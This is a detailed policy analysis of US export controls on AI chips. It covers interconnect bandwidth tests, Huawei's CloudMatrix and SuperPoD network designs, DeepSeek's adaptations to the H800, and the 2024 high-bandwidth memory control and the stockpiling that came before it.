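Huawei presented its argument in May 2026 in He's keynote speech at ISCAS, an international conference on circuits and systems. The central proposal was to measure progress by time instead of transistor size. Huawei calls this the Tau Scaling Law, after the Greek letter τ that engineers use for a delay. Huawei (2026) predicts that its high-end chips will reach a transistor density equivalent to that of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

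The accompanying paper by He starts from the premise that smaller transistors were useful only because they made computers faster. Shrinking them has become expensive for everyone. Designing a 2 nm chip costs more than a billion dollars, and the cost per transistor no longer falls. Huawei had to face this early because it lost access to the best lithography, but He expects the rest of the industry to face it too. The paper therefore recommends that designers look for delay in the transistor, the circuit, the chip and the whole data centre, and remove it where that is cheapest. According to He, moving data uses over 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster, so bringing the data closer may be worth more than speeding up the arithmetic.

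In a conventional accelerator package, memory, network links and power all reach the logic die through its edges. If a square die has sides of length N, its computing capacity grows with its area, N², but the capacity of its edge connections grows only with N. Doubling the side length gives the die four times as many arithmetic units but only twice the bandwidth, so each unit gets half as much data. Better transistors make this worse because they add computing capacity without lengthening the edges. He's solution is to bring memory, power and optical links in through the top and bottom faces of the die, where capacity also grows with N². Huawei expects this "3D Folding" to raise the amount of hardware it can integrate more than a hundredfold by 2035.

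The geometry is correct, and it explains why stacking appeals even to companies with no lithography problem. This limits the argument for Huawei in particular, since Nvidia also has long-term plans to put memory on top of logic. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®–Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* found "little new here" and raised the problems of cost, heat and design software. The 1.4 nm comparison covers only density, and Epoch AI expects a stacked chip of this kind to trail a real 1.4 nm chip in power efficiency, yield and cost.

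He's paper is more careful than the publicity around it. It concedes that "τ is a time law, not a joule law", so a system that runs ten times faster on ten times the power would satisfy the theory but overload the power grid. It calls for new design software that can treat several stacked dies as one circuit, which it describes as the most important investment of the next decade. It also says that folding is worthwhile only if the shorter wires save more time than the vertical connections add. He reports that phone processors and memory have met this condition, but does not claim that AI accelerators have.

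## Links between chips: the 2022 bandwidth limit and Huawei's large systems

A large AI model does not fit on one accelerator, so developers split it over many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. A chip does no useful work while it waits for data, so slow links waste part of what a good chip can do. In 2022 the US government tried to use this effect against China. Fast links can partly make up for weaker chips, which is how Huawei uses them.

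### The 600 GB/s test

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both a computing threshold and a link threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the computing threshold at 4,800, measured as the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second reaches it. The link threshold was 600 GB/s, the total across all of the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding links to memory. The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" that rate, so a manufacturer could not avoid it by limiting a chip's link speed with a software lock that the buyer could remove.

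According to Fortune (2023), the White House chose link speed as the test because chips with fast links are especially suited to networking in data centres and supercomputers. The test also did not cover gaming cards, which can do a lot of arithmetic but have slow links.

The rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering either figure. In November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia began selling the A800 in China to replace the A100. It reduced the link speed from 600 GB/s, exactly at the limit, to 400 GB/s. The Express Tribune reported that Nvidia told Reuters the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit.

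The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, followed in 2023. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*, which puts its link speed at around 300 GB/s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s on the H100. DeepSeek's figure is more likely to be right, because its engineers trained models on H800s and had to plan around their link speed.

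The H800 kept almost all of the H100's computing power. Nvidia slowed the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which is useful for scientific simulation but hardly for AI. The H100 scores about 15,800 on the rule's scale, more than three times the threshold. Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip far above the computing limit as long as its links were slow.

### Why slow links did not stop training

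DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. In its servers, Nvidia's NVLink connects eight chips, and a network called InfiniBand connects the servers. After the cut, an H800 could send 200 GB/s in each direction over NVLink (about 160 in practice), but only 50 GB/s over InfiniBand (about 40 in practice). A large training run uses thousands of chips spread across many servers. The rule slowed NVLink, but it was still four times as fast as InfiniBand, which most of the data had to cross anyway.

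The engineers then designed the model around this four-to-one ratio. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many separate sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer has 256 experts, and the model sends every token to eight of them, plus one expert that all tokens share. If those eight were on eight different servers, the token would have to cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek put the experts into eight groups, one per server, and allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers. The sending chip transmits one copy to each of those servers, where NVLink carries it to the chips holding the chosen experts. Each token therefore crosses InfiniBand at most four times instead of eight, which halves the maximum time spent on those crossings.

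DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic of a single layer across several chips and needs very fast links between them. It scheduled the work so that chips computed on one batch of data while another was being sent. Sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halved that traffic.

These methods left less of the chip free for computation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that communication took up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks during training, or about 15%. An H100 would also have needed some of its blocks for communication, so the export version caused only part of this loss. Other companies may have lost more, because DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good. But a loss of this size delays a training run by days or weeks rather than preventing it.

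Link speed matters more when a finished model generates text for users. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates how long each layer of V3 needs to send tokens to the experts and collect the results, if each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time:

time = (1 + 2 bytes) × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 values ÷ bandwidth

Each value takes 1 byte when sent out and 2 bytes when it comes back. At InfiniBand's 50 GB/s, sending the values out and back takes 121 microseconds. DeepSeek alternates between two batches, which doubles the time per layer, and the model has 61 layers, so each token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds and each user can get at most about 67 tokens a second. If all the chips were in one Nvidia NVL72 rack, with 900 GB/s each, the same formula would give 0.82 milliseconds per token, or about 1,200 tokens a second.

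Both results are theoretical maximums that no real system reaches, but the eighteenfold difference comes entirely from a fast network that extends beyond one server. The 2022 test measured the speed of one chip's links and did not limit how many chips those links could connect.

### From link speed to silicon area

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using its interconnect bandwidth test after a year. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that BIS had learned that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the new version of entry 3A090 dropped interconnect bandwidth and added a measure called performance density.

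The rule kept the old computing measure and renamed it total processing performance, or TPP. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. A data-centre chip falls under the new rule if it meets any row of this table:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, most restricted | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, most restricted | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
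| 3A090.b, exporter may sell after notifying BIS | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, exporter may sell after notifying BIS | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The first row was enough to stop the A800 and H800. The density rows address what a US official, quoted by Export Compliance Daily, called "chiplet workarounds". For example, an 800 mm² chip with a TPP of 8,000 has a density of 10. A manufacturer could split the design into four 200 mm² chips with a TPP of 2,000 each and let the customer wire them together. Each small chip would be well below 4,800, but its density would still be 10, so the rule would still apply. Splitting the design into eight would bring each chip down to 1,000 and out of the rule, but the customer would then need eight packages and many links to match the original chip's performance.

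Like the 600 GB/s test, the density test is therefore meant to stop a buyer from combining many permitted chips into a system as good as a forbidden one. It limits the silicon itself, which is harder to alter than a link speed. Nvidia could turn an H100 into an H800 by limiting its links, but a chip has to do less arithmetic to meet the density limit.

The change also removed Nvidia's reason to slow the links. Its next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's computing power, but it kept the full link bandwidth of 900 GB/s and had faster memory than the H100. It was therefore poor for training but good for generating text.

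### How bandwidth came back

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made link speed a reason to restrict chips again, 18 months after BIS had dropped its 2022 bandwidth test. This time the requirement came in a notice to the company instead of a published rule. The government allowed H20 sales to resume that summer.

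The January 2026 rule on the H200 moves licence applications for certain chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s (Federal Register, 2026). The rule sets no ceiling on interconnect bandwidth. The exporter must state the chip's interconnect bandwidth in its application and explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips do not exceed the stated figure.

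BIS now defines interconnect bandwidth as the total over all inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding links to other chips in the same package. The rule also requires every connection to memory to count as either memory or interconnect bandwidth, so that a designer can't put memory at the far end of a network link and argue that the link counts as neither. But only memory bandwidth has a limit, so a designer could still move some traffic to the interconnect side, where the exporter just has to report it.

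The two decisions imply opposite views of how much links matter. If interconnect bandwidth was a reason to stop the H20, it is hard to see why the H200 should face no bandwidth limit, since its links are just as fast and it has over six times the computing power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. That comparison covers only computing power. The H200's fast links also let buyers combine chips into larger systems without the losses that DeepSeek had to engineer around.

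### How CloudMatrix 384 joins its chips

None of these rules limits what Huawei does with its own chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in one scale-up domain, more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's NVL72. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe its design in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Most of them work at Huawei, and the rest work at SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that runs AI models for customers.

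The system has two levels of switches, chips that direct data from one link to another:

1. Each server holds eight Ascends, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Every Ascend and every processor connects to the switches in its own server.
2. There are 48 servers, which fill 12 racks. Four more racks hold only switches, 112 chips in seven groups of 16.
3. Each of a server's seven switch chips belongs to one of the seven groups and has a link to all 16 chips in it.
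4. Each switch chip in the four extra racks has 48 ports, one for every server.

Data that leaves a server goes up to one of the 112 switches and down to the destination server. The links out of each server can carry as much as the links inside it, and the upper switches can carry everything the servers send. Engineers call such a network non-blocking because every chip can transmit at full speed at the same time. Each Ascend gets about 400 GB/s in each direction. Zuo and colleagues report that sending data between servers reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

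The system has 384 processors because each switch chip has 48 ports, which allows up to 48 servers with eight processors each. To connect more processors while keeping the network non-blocking, Huawei would need switches with more ports or a third level of switches.

This design needs a lot of hardware. Multiplying out the figures gives 336 switch chips in the servers and 112 above them, a total of 448, or more than one for each accelerator. There are also 5,376 links between the two levels. These run between racks, a distance over which copper cables would lose too much signal, so Huawei uses optical fibre with a device at each end that converts between electrical signals and light. The NVL72 keeps everything within one rack and can use copper, which is cheaper, draws less power and rarely breaks. If 1% of CloudMatrix's optical links failed each year (an invented rate), the operator would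 have to repair about one a week.

### What Huawei measured

Zuo and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. They compared their results with published figures for Nvidia chips, including some for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

| System | Prompt tokens per second, per chip | Generated tokens per second, per chip | Generated tokens per second, per TFLOPS |
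|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix (910C) | 5,655 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| H100 with SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| H800, DeepSeek's blog | 4,026 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| H800, DeepSeek's profiling data | 7,839 | 2,325 | 1.17 |

So a 910C in this system does about 90% as much work as an H100, even though it has only about three-quarters of the H100's peak 8-bit computing power. The paper's headline figure for prompts, 6,688 tokens a second, is higher than the one in the table because it is based on the assumption that work is spread perfectly evenly among the experts. SGLang's comparable figure, under the same assumption, is 7,417.

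Huawei emphasises the last column, where it comes first, but dividing by computing power favours the 910C. Memory bandwidth usually limits text generation, and the 910C has almost the same memory bandwidth as an H100 but less computing power. It would therefore score better on this measure even if the network contributed nothing.

The tests used only 256 of the 384 chips, and at most 160 worked together on generation. The Nvidia systems were ordinary eight-chip servers, which lack the large group of fast-linked chips that is supposed to be CloudMatrix's advantage. A comparison with the NVL72, its real competitor, would be much more informative. The results also depend on how long users are willing to wait. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, but only 538 with a limit of 15 milliseconds, because it could serve far fewer users at once.

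DeepSeek's formula gives a rough estimate of 1.8 milliseconds per token for communication alone at 400 GB/s. The fastest result that Zuo and colleagues report is 14.9 milliseconds, about eight times as long. Bandwidth between chips was therefore probably not the main limit. The rest of the time may have gone into computation, reading from memory or the fixed delay of sending each message.

The shared network also lets any chip read from a common pool of memory spread over the servers, so the operator needs to keep only one copy of each model. Zuo and colleagues estimate that a group of chips could switch to a different model in about 5 seconds, compared with 281 seconds if each server kept its own store. They describe these times as illustrative.

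All of this concerns running a finished model. In the best-known attempt to train one on Huawei's Ascend chips, DeepSeek could not complete a run for its R2 model, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI blames Huawei's immature software, which a faster network does not fix.

Zuo and colleagues give no figure for power use. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kW, almost four times as much as a Blackwell NVL72, for about 1.7 times the 16-bit computing performance, which works out to 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Older transistors probably account for most of the difference, and the switches and optical links add to it. China has been adding generating capacity quickly, so its companies may accept the higher energy use more readily than American ones would, but they still have to pay for the electricity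 and cooling.

### The SuperPoD and its hierarchy

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI compares the two companies' systems:

| System | Chips | Each chip can send | Links | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | optical | shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | optical | late 2026 |
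| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 TB/s | optical | late 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | copper | shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | copper | second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 TB/s | both | 2028 |

A full SuperPoD has about 17 times the peak 4-bit performance of an NVL72 with B300 chips, but uses 114 times as many accelerators. The table's connection speeds for the Ascend 950 and the B300 measure different things, so the Ascend's slightly higher figure doesn't show that its connection is faster.

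An NVL72 is non-blocking, so each chip can always send data at the full 900 GB/s, whichever chips in the rack receive it. The SuperPoD's 1 TB/s is injection bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. How fast the data arrives depends on the rest of the network. Each level of a non-blocking network has to carry everything that the chips can send at once, which is about 154 TB/s for CloudMatrix and would be 8,192 TB/s for the SuperPoD, 53 times as much. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei cannot build a non-blocking network on this scale.

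Huawei uses a hierarchy called UB-Mesh instead. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips have the shortest connections and the most bandwidth. Data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, and the link with the least bandwidth limits its speed.

The effect is easy to calculate for one boundary. If *n* chips send data across it at once and share it equally:

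bandwidth per chip = the smaller of (injection bandwidth) and (capacity of the boundary ÷ *n*)

Huawei has not published the capacity of the links between its pods, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose each chip is rated at 1 TB/s, and the links leaving a 1,024-chip pod carry 256 TB/s in total. If 100 chips send data to other pods at once, each can use its full 1 TB/s. If all 1,024 do, each gets a quarter of that, though the specification sheet would still list 1 TB/s.

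Direct links between neighbours create a similar problem on a smaller scale. If a chip divides its 1 TB/s equally among 14 neighbours, it can send only about 71 GB/s directly to any one of them, and has to route any further traffic to that neighbour through other chips.

To judge the SuperPoD, a buyer would need to know its pairwise bandwidth (the rate at which two given chips can exchange data) and its bisection bandwidth (the total capacity between one half of the system and the other). Epoch AI notes that Huawei publishes neither figure.

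Nvidia's systems also have slower links between racks than within them. A chip in one NVL72 can send only 100 GB/s to a chip in another, a ninth of what it can send inside its own rack. So a SuperPoD that guaranteed even 150 GB/s between its most distant chips would have more bandwidth than Nvidia's system at that distance, though far less within groups of 72. Nvidia's design suits work that fits in one rack, and its chips are powerful enough that a lot of demanding work does. Nvidia has therefore had less reason to build anything larger.

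The SuperPoD is best suited to a mixture-of-experts model spread across very many chips. Each chip then holds few experts and reads less from memory for each token, which partly makes up for the chip's weakness. The messages between chips are also small. Epoch AI cites Huawei's claim that 96% of them are two bytes long, so the number of messages a chip can handle each second matters more than the bandwidth of its links. The SuperPoD would be much less suited to work that requires every chip to exchange large amounts of data with every other chip.

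Assembly may be the more immediate problem. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing its 72-chip rack, and Huawei has to get more than a hundred times as many chips working together. Until someone outside Huawei measures a full SuperPoD on real workloads, its size is evidence of what Huawei can design, but only weak evidence of the performance customers will get.

### Which parts outsiders could watch

A system with this many links needs large quantities of a few specialised parts, which governments could in principle monitor as well as the accelerators.

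| Part | What it does | Main makers | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch chip | directs data between links | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell; Huawei for its own systems | can design them, needs an advanced foundry |
| Optical module | converts electrical signals to light and back | Innolight and Eoptolink of China, Coherent of the US | leads the world |
| Laser | supplies the light inside the module | Lumentum, Coherent and Broadcom of the US, Mitsubishi Electric of Japan | makes simpler types, imports many of the fastest |
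| Signal processor | corrects distortion in the signal | Marvell and Broadcom of the US | imports most of them |

Optical modules are a poor target for export controls because China exports them. Innolight and Eoptolink supply many of the modules in American data centres, including those that connect Nvidia's chips. The lasers and signal processors inside them look more promising as targets, since Chinese module makers buy many of these parts from American companies. But a ban on selling the parts to China would also interrupt the supply of finished modules to the United States, at least until other manufacturers could expand. China could also retaliate through its export restrictions on indium phosphide, which many of these lasers are made from.

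A ban on signal processors might not affect Huawei much. Some optical modules omit the processor and have the chips at either end correct the signal instead. This saves power but works only over short distances. SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei's CloudMatrix uses these modules.

US rules already cover some of this equipment loosely. The export control list has an entry for equipment that connects computers at more than 80 MB/s, a speed that almost any modern network exceeds. The entry appears in the text of the 2022 rule, but only under anti-terrorism controls, which are aimed at countries such as Iran and North Korea. A stronger provision requires exporters to get a licence for many kinds of goods, including components, if they know that the goods will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of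 64-bit computing power, or 200 of 32-bit, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. In 2023 it explained that it meant thousands of processor cores in one place, joined by a fast network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet.

That provision could apply to a laser or a signal processor, depending on what the seller knows. A company that sells a million lasers to a module maker in Suzhou doesn't know which will end up in a SuperPoD. Huawei's Entity List designation restricts direct sales to the company, but it has the same weakness when the parts arrive inside another company's module.

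Switch chips are a better point to watch. Only a few companies design them, the fastest ones need an advanced foundry, and the network's layout determines how many a system needs. A CloudMatrix uses seven switch chips in its servers for every eight accelerators, plus another 112 for the whole system. Anyone who knew how many switch chips Huawei had received could estimate how many of these systems it could build.

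Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC makes the switch chips for Huawei's scale-up network, and that Huawei obtains them through shell companies and is stockpiling them. They believe the same of Huawei's data-centre processor, which they say uses TSMC's 5 nm process. These claims are not established, but they are plausible, since Huawei had already obtained millions of Ascend dies from TSMC through an intermediary. A switch chip may also be easier to disguise than an accelerator, because it does little arithmetic and ordinary data centres use similar chips.

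If they are right, Huawei has been saving SMIC's scarce capacity for its Ascend accelerators. How much capacity this saves depends on the size of the switch chip, which Huawei has not disclosed. If each switch chip measured 300 mm², the 448 in a CloudMatrix would need about a quarter as much silicon as its 384 accelerators. If TSMC stopped supplying the switch chips, SMIC would have to make them, and Patel and colleagues expect this would noticeably reduce the wafers left for Ascend. They consider the existing checks on foundry customers insufficient. Stricter checks at TSMC would cover switch chips without interfering with the trade in optical modules, but they would not affect any chips Huawei has already stockpiled.

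An independent laboratory could test the claim by opening one of the switch chips, as TechInsights did with the 910C.

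## The December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory

Until the end of 2024, most Chinese companies could legally buy foreign HBM, such as the Korean stacks in Huawei's 910C. CSIS notes that the US controls of 2022 and 2023 put no country-wide limit on HBM sales to China. A Chinese designer could therefore get logic dies from SMIC and memory from Korea.

BIS closed that route on 2 December 2024 by adding HBM to entry 3A090. Exporters had until 31 December to comply.

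### Why BIS could single out memory

The memory maker finishes and tests each HBM stack before shipping it to a packaging company, so the stack usually crosses a border as a separate item with its own seller and buyer. BIS can therefore cut off the memory even when it cannot stop SMIC from making the logic.

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of the world's HBM wafers, and that HBM accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip. All three companies have large American customers they could lose.

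The Bureau of Industry and Security set out its reasoning in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Chinese accelerators relied on imported HBM, so a shortage would slow China's attempt to make its own AI chips.

### The legal test

The rule applies to memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB/s per square millimetre:

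memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack or package (GB/s) ÷ its area (mm²)

If the stack is already inside a package, the exporter uses the figures for the package. These approximate figures for typical products show how the test separates HBM from other memory:

| Memory | Bandwidth | Area | Density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, used in graphics cards | 64 GB/s | 168 mm² | 0.4 | not covered |
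| HBM2 | 256 GB/s | 92 mm² | 2.8 | covered, with a possible exception |
| HBM2E | 410 GB/s | 110 mm² | 3.7 | covered |
| HBM3E, as in the B300 | 1,000 GB/s | 121 mm² | 8.3 | covered |

BIS stated that every HBM stack then in production was above the limit. It limited bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth because a designer could get around a total bandwidth limit by using more, smaller stacks. The limit applies whatever the memory is called, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by departing from the industry's official HBM standard.

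CSIS gives the threshold as 3.3, which is the ceiling for the licence exception described below. The practical difference is small, because exporters can still send HBM2, which dates from 2016, to China under strict conditions, while anything faster needs a licence that BIS reviews with a presumption of denial.

### Reach over Korean memory

Two of the three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, Samsung and SK Hynix, are Korean, so a rule limited to American exports would have stopped only Micron. BIS covered the Korean memory with a foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The rule applies because both companies make all their chips with American machines. Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM and Semiconductor Equipment to China* described Samsung as the more exposed of the two.

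The licence requirement covers shipments to China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so Huawei cannot avoid it by having a subsidiary in Vietnam buy the memory. But for foreign companies with operations in China, BIS presumes that it will approve the licence if neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of the listed countries.

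### Memory already joined to a processor

The HBM entry does not cover a package that combines HBM with logic if the package's main function is processing. Exporters classify such a package by its computing power and performance density, under the parts of 3A090 that apply to accelerators, and do not classify the memory inside it separately.

Each HBM stack has its own logic die at the bottom, which passes data between the memory and the processor. BIS specified in the rule that a stack attached to this kind of control interface still counts as memory, because a seller could otherwise have argued that every stack was already "packaged with logic".

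BIS said that it was concerned about HBM sold by itself, and that the rules on finished chips adequately covered any memory inside them. This reasoning is sensible for an H100, which is restricted anyway, but much less convincing for a chip with plenty of fast memory and very little computing power.

### A licence exception that counts stacks

BIS also created a licence exception, which lets a company ship some HBM to China for packaging without applying for a licence. It works as follows:

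1. The exporter checks that it qualifies. It must have its headquarters in the United States or in one of a group of partner countries that includes South Korea, and its ultimate parent cannot be in China or another listed country.
2. It checks the memory. Only stacks with a density below 3.3 qualify, which in practice means HBM2.
3. It sells directly to the company that designed the chip into which the memory will go. Sales through distributors do not qualify.
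4. It ships directly to the packaging site. The only permitted intermediaries are freight and customs agents hired by that site. The site cannot be at a facility in China that also produces advanced chips.
5. If an American or allied company owns the site, the site packages the memory and sends the finished chips to the designer. It then confirms in writing to the chips' producer that it packaged the HBM and shipped it to that designer.
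6. If anyone else owns the site, such as a Chinese OSAT, it must return the finished chips to the exporter. The exporter counts the HBM units in them, compares the total with the number it sent, and only then forwards the chips to the designer.
7. If the two numbers differ by more than 1%, the exporter must stop dealing in these goods with that designer and that site until it has explained the difference. If it cannot, it has 60 days from finding the discrepancy to report it to BIS, with the dates, quantities, names, end use and steps taken.

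In both cases, the finished chip must generally stay below the thresholds for restricted accelerators. Companies must keep the written confirmation and the count as export control records.

If an exporter sends 100,000 stacks to a Chinese packaging site and gets back chips containing 98,500, the 1.5% shortfall stops shipments. Ordinary packaging losses can easily exceed 1%, so the site would presumably have to return its failed packages along with the good ones to avoid a similar shortfall after every batch. BIS expected about ten discrepancy reports a year.

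The procedure is unusual among US controls because it requires someone to count the components entering and leaving a factory. It also treats sites differently depending on who owns them, accepting confirmation from an allied packager but requiring a Chinese one to send the goods back. Its weakness is that neither the confirmation nor the count shows what the designer does with the chips after delivery. The exception covers only memory from a generation that leading accelerators stopped using years ago, so it is better seen as a model for monitoring than as a large part of the current controls.

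### Thirteen million stacks

By the time the rule took effect, Chinese companies had already bought a great deal of HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that they obtained 13 million stacks, of which Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million. Samsung shipped 7 million of those between the announcement and the compliance date. A 910C uses about eight stacks, so the estimate converts into accelerators like this:

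| Source | Stacks | 910C packages at eight stacks each |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, before the announcement | 4.4 million | 550,000 |
| Samsung, 2–31 December 2024 | 7.0 million | 875,000 |
| Other suppliers and routes | 1.6 million | 200,000 |
| Total | 13.0 million | 1,625,000 |

This is the source of the widely repeated figure of 1.6 million 910Cs, which assumes that every package works. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for the 910C, the same memory would be enough for 1.3 million working 910Cs.

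The total can be compared with Huawei's output, which Patel and colleagues estimate at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If a 910B needs four stacks, since it has one logic die and the 910C has two, those chips contain about 8 million stacks. With packaging losses, Huawei would have used nearly 10 million. The other 3 million or so could have gone to other Chinese designers or stayed in storage. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out around the end of 2025, which is plausible only if other companies used most of the remainder.

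These figures are all estimates from one research firm, SemiAnalysis. AI Frontiers gives the same total but attributes all of it to Samsung, with 6 million stacks before the announcement and 7 million after. It seems to use SemiAnalysis's numbers, so the matching total does not independently confirm them.

Samsung blamed export controls for a fall in HBM sales in the first quarter of 2025, when its chip division's profit dropped by roughly 40%, according to The Star's *Samsung chip profit hurt by export controls, falling prices* (2025). A rush of orders in December followed by a ban would have that effect. But prices had also fallen, and Samsung said that some customers were waiting for its newer HBM3E, so its results don't prove that there was a rush.

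The Korea Times' *US regulations on China-bound chips to weigh on Samsung Electronics* (2025) reports that Samsung declined to confirm anything about its clients. The two Korean companies have said they no longer sell to Huawei. This could be true even if SemiAnalysis is right about the stockpile, because SemiAnalysis says Samsung sold the memory to other Chinese customers, which passed it on.

### How advance notice weakened the rule

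Chinese companies could tell from public signals that a control was coming. In August 2024, Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* reported that they had been stockpiling since the start of the year, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half. The following month Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, publicly hinted at restrictions, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Signals Additional Sanctions on Chinese HBM*. According to AI Frontiers, the US government signalled the control for nine months before publishing the rule.

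BIS then allowed exports to continue for another 29 days. If SemiAnalysis's estimate is right, more than half of the stockpile arrived in that period: 7 million stacks, enough for 875,000 accelerators. Samsung is unlikely to have made that many in a month on top of its other orders, so much of the memory was probably already in storage, and an immediate ban would have blocked its export. A ban would not necessarily have stopped all 7 million stacks, since buyers who expected one would have ordered more in November.

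Advance notice gives exporters time to work out which of their products a rule covers, and it avoids surprising allies, who would resent it. AI Frontiers acknowledges the trade-off but argues that speed should come first. The argument is stronger for HBM than for chipmaking equipment. The foreign direct product rule gave the United States legal authority over Korean memory from the first day, but for equipment the United States relied on Japan and the Netherlands to pass their own controls.

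BIS has since shown that it can move faster. It filed its November 2026 rule on remote access to accelerators for public inspection on a Monday, and the rule took effect that Thursday. Goods already in transit got a conditional 30-day allowance, according to Morrison Foerster. A similar arrangement in 2024 would have protected such shipments without leaving a month for new orders.

### Memory inside other products

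After the control took effect, some HBM continued to reach China inside packaged chips. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, reported that the chips had too little computing power to count as restricted accelerators, and that buyers wanted them for the memory. BIS had assumed that its rules on finished chips would cover any HBM inside them. Those rules are based on computing power, so a product could contain restricted memory without being restricted itself.

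The analysts noticed the trade from company accounts. Revenue at CoAsia Electronics, which they described as Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, rose sharply from the start of 2025, just after the ban on loose stacks. They said Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design company, also took part. They described the shipments as technically allowed, so the gap in the rule is a larger part of the problem than any one firm's conduct.

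A jump in revenue is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of where the goods ended up. The evidence that the trade stopped is also weak. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed it had stopped because revenue had returned to normal after they exposed it. But sellers could also have switched to companies whose accounts nobody was watching, and the analysts acknowledged that HBM might still be reaching China by other routes. No public estimate shows how many of the 13 million stacks reached China this way.

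The licence exception's checks would not have helped, because they apply to loose stacks sent to China for packaging. The memory makers' records would be a better starting point. The three makers know how many stacks they sold and to whom, and a packaging company knows how many went into each product. If BIS collected those figures, it could look for customers whose HBM purchases did not match the chips they sell, instead of waiting for an outside analyst to notice unusual accounts.

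### The case for tighter controls

Patel and colleagues argue that no HBM should reach China. They forecast in 2025 that Chinese companies would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that China's logic capacity would allow more than 5 million 910Cs if memory were unlimited. They also want closer cooperation with South Korea and want intelligence agencies to focus more on smuggling.

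The gap between 300,000 and 5 million overstates the control's effect. The higher figure assumes that SMIC's advanced capacity goes to Ascends instead of phone chips and other companies' accelerators, and that Huawei can package and sell that many. The lower figure assumes that Huawei will not ship accelerators without HBM, but Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators use slower memory, which Patel and colleagues dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. The control has probably made many of Huawei's chips worse as well as making its best chips scarcer.

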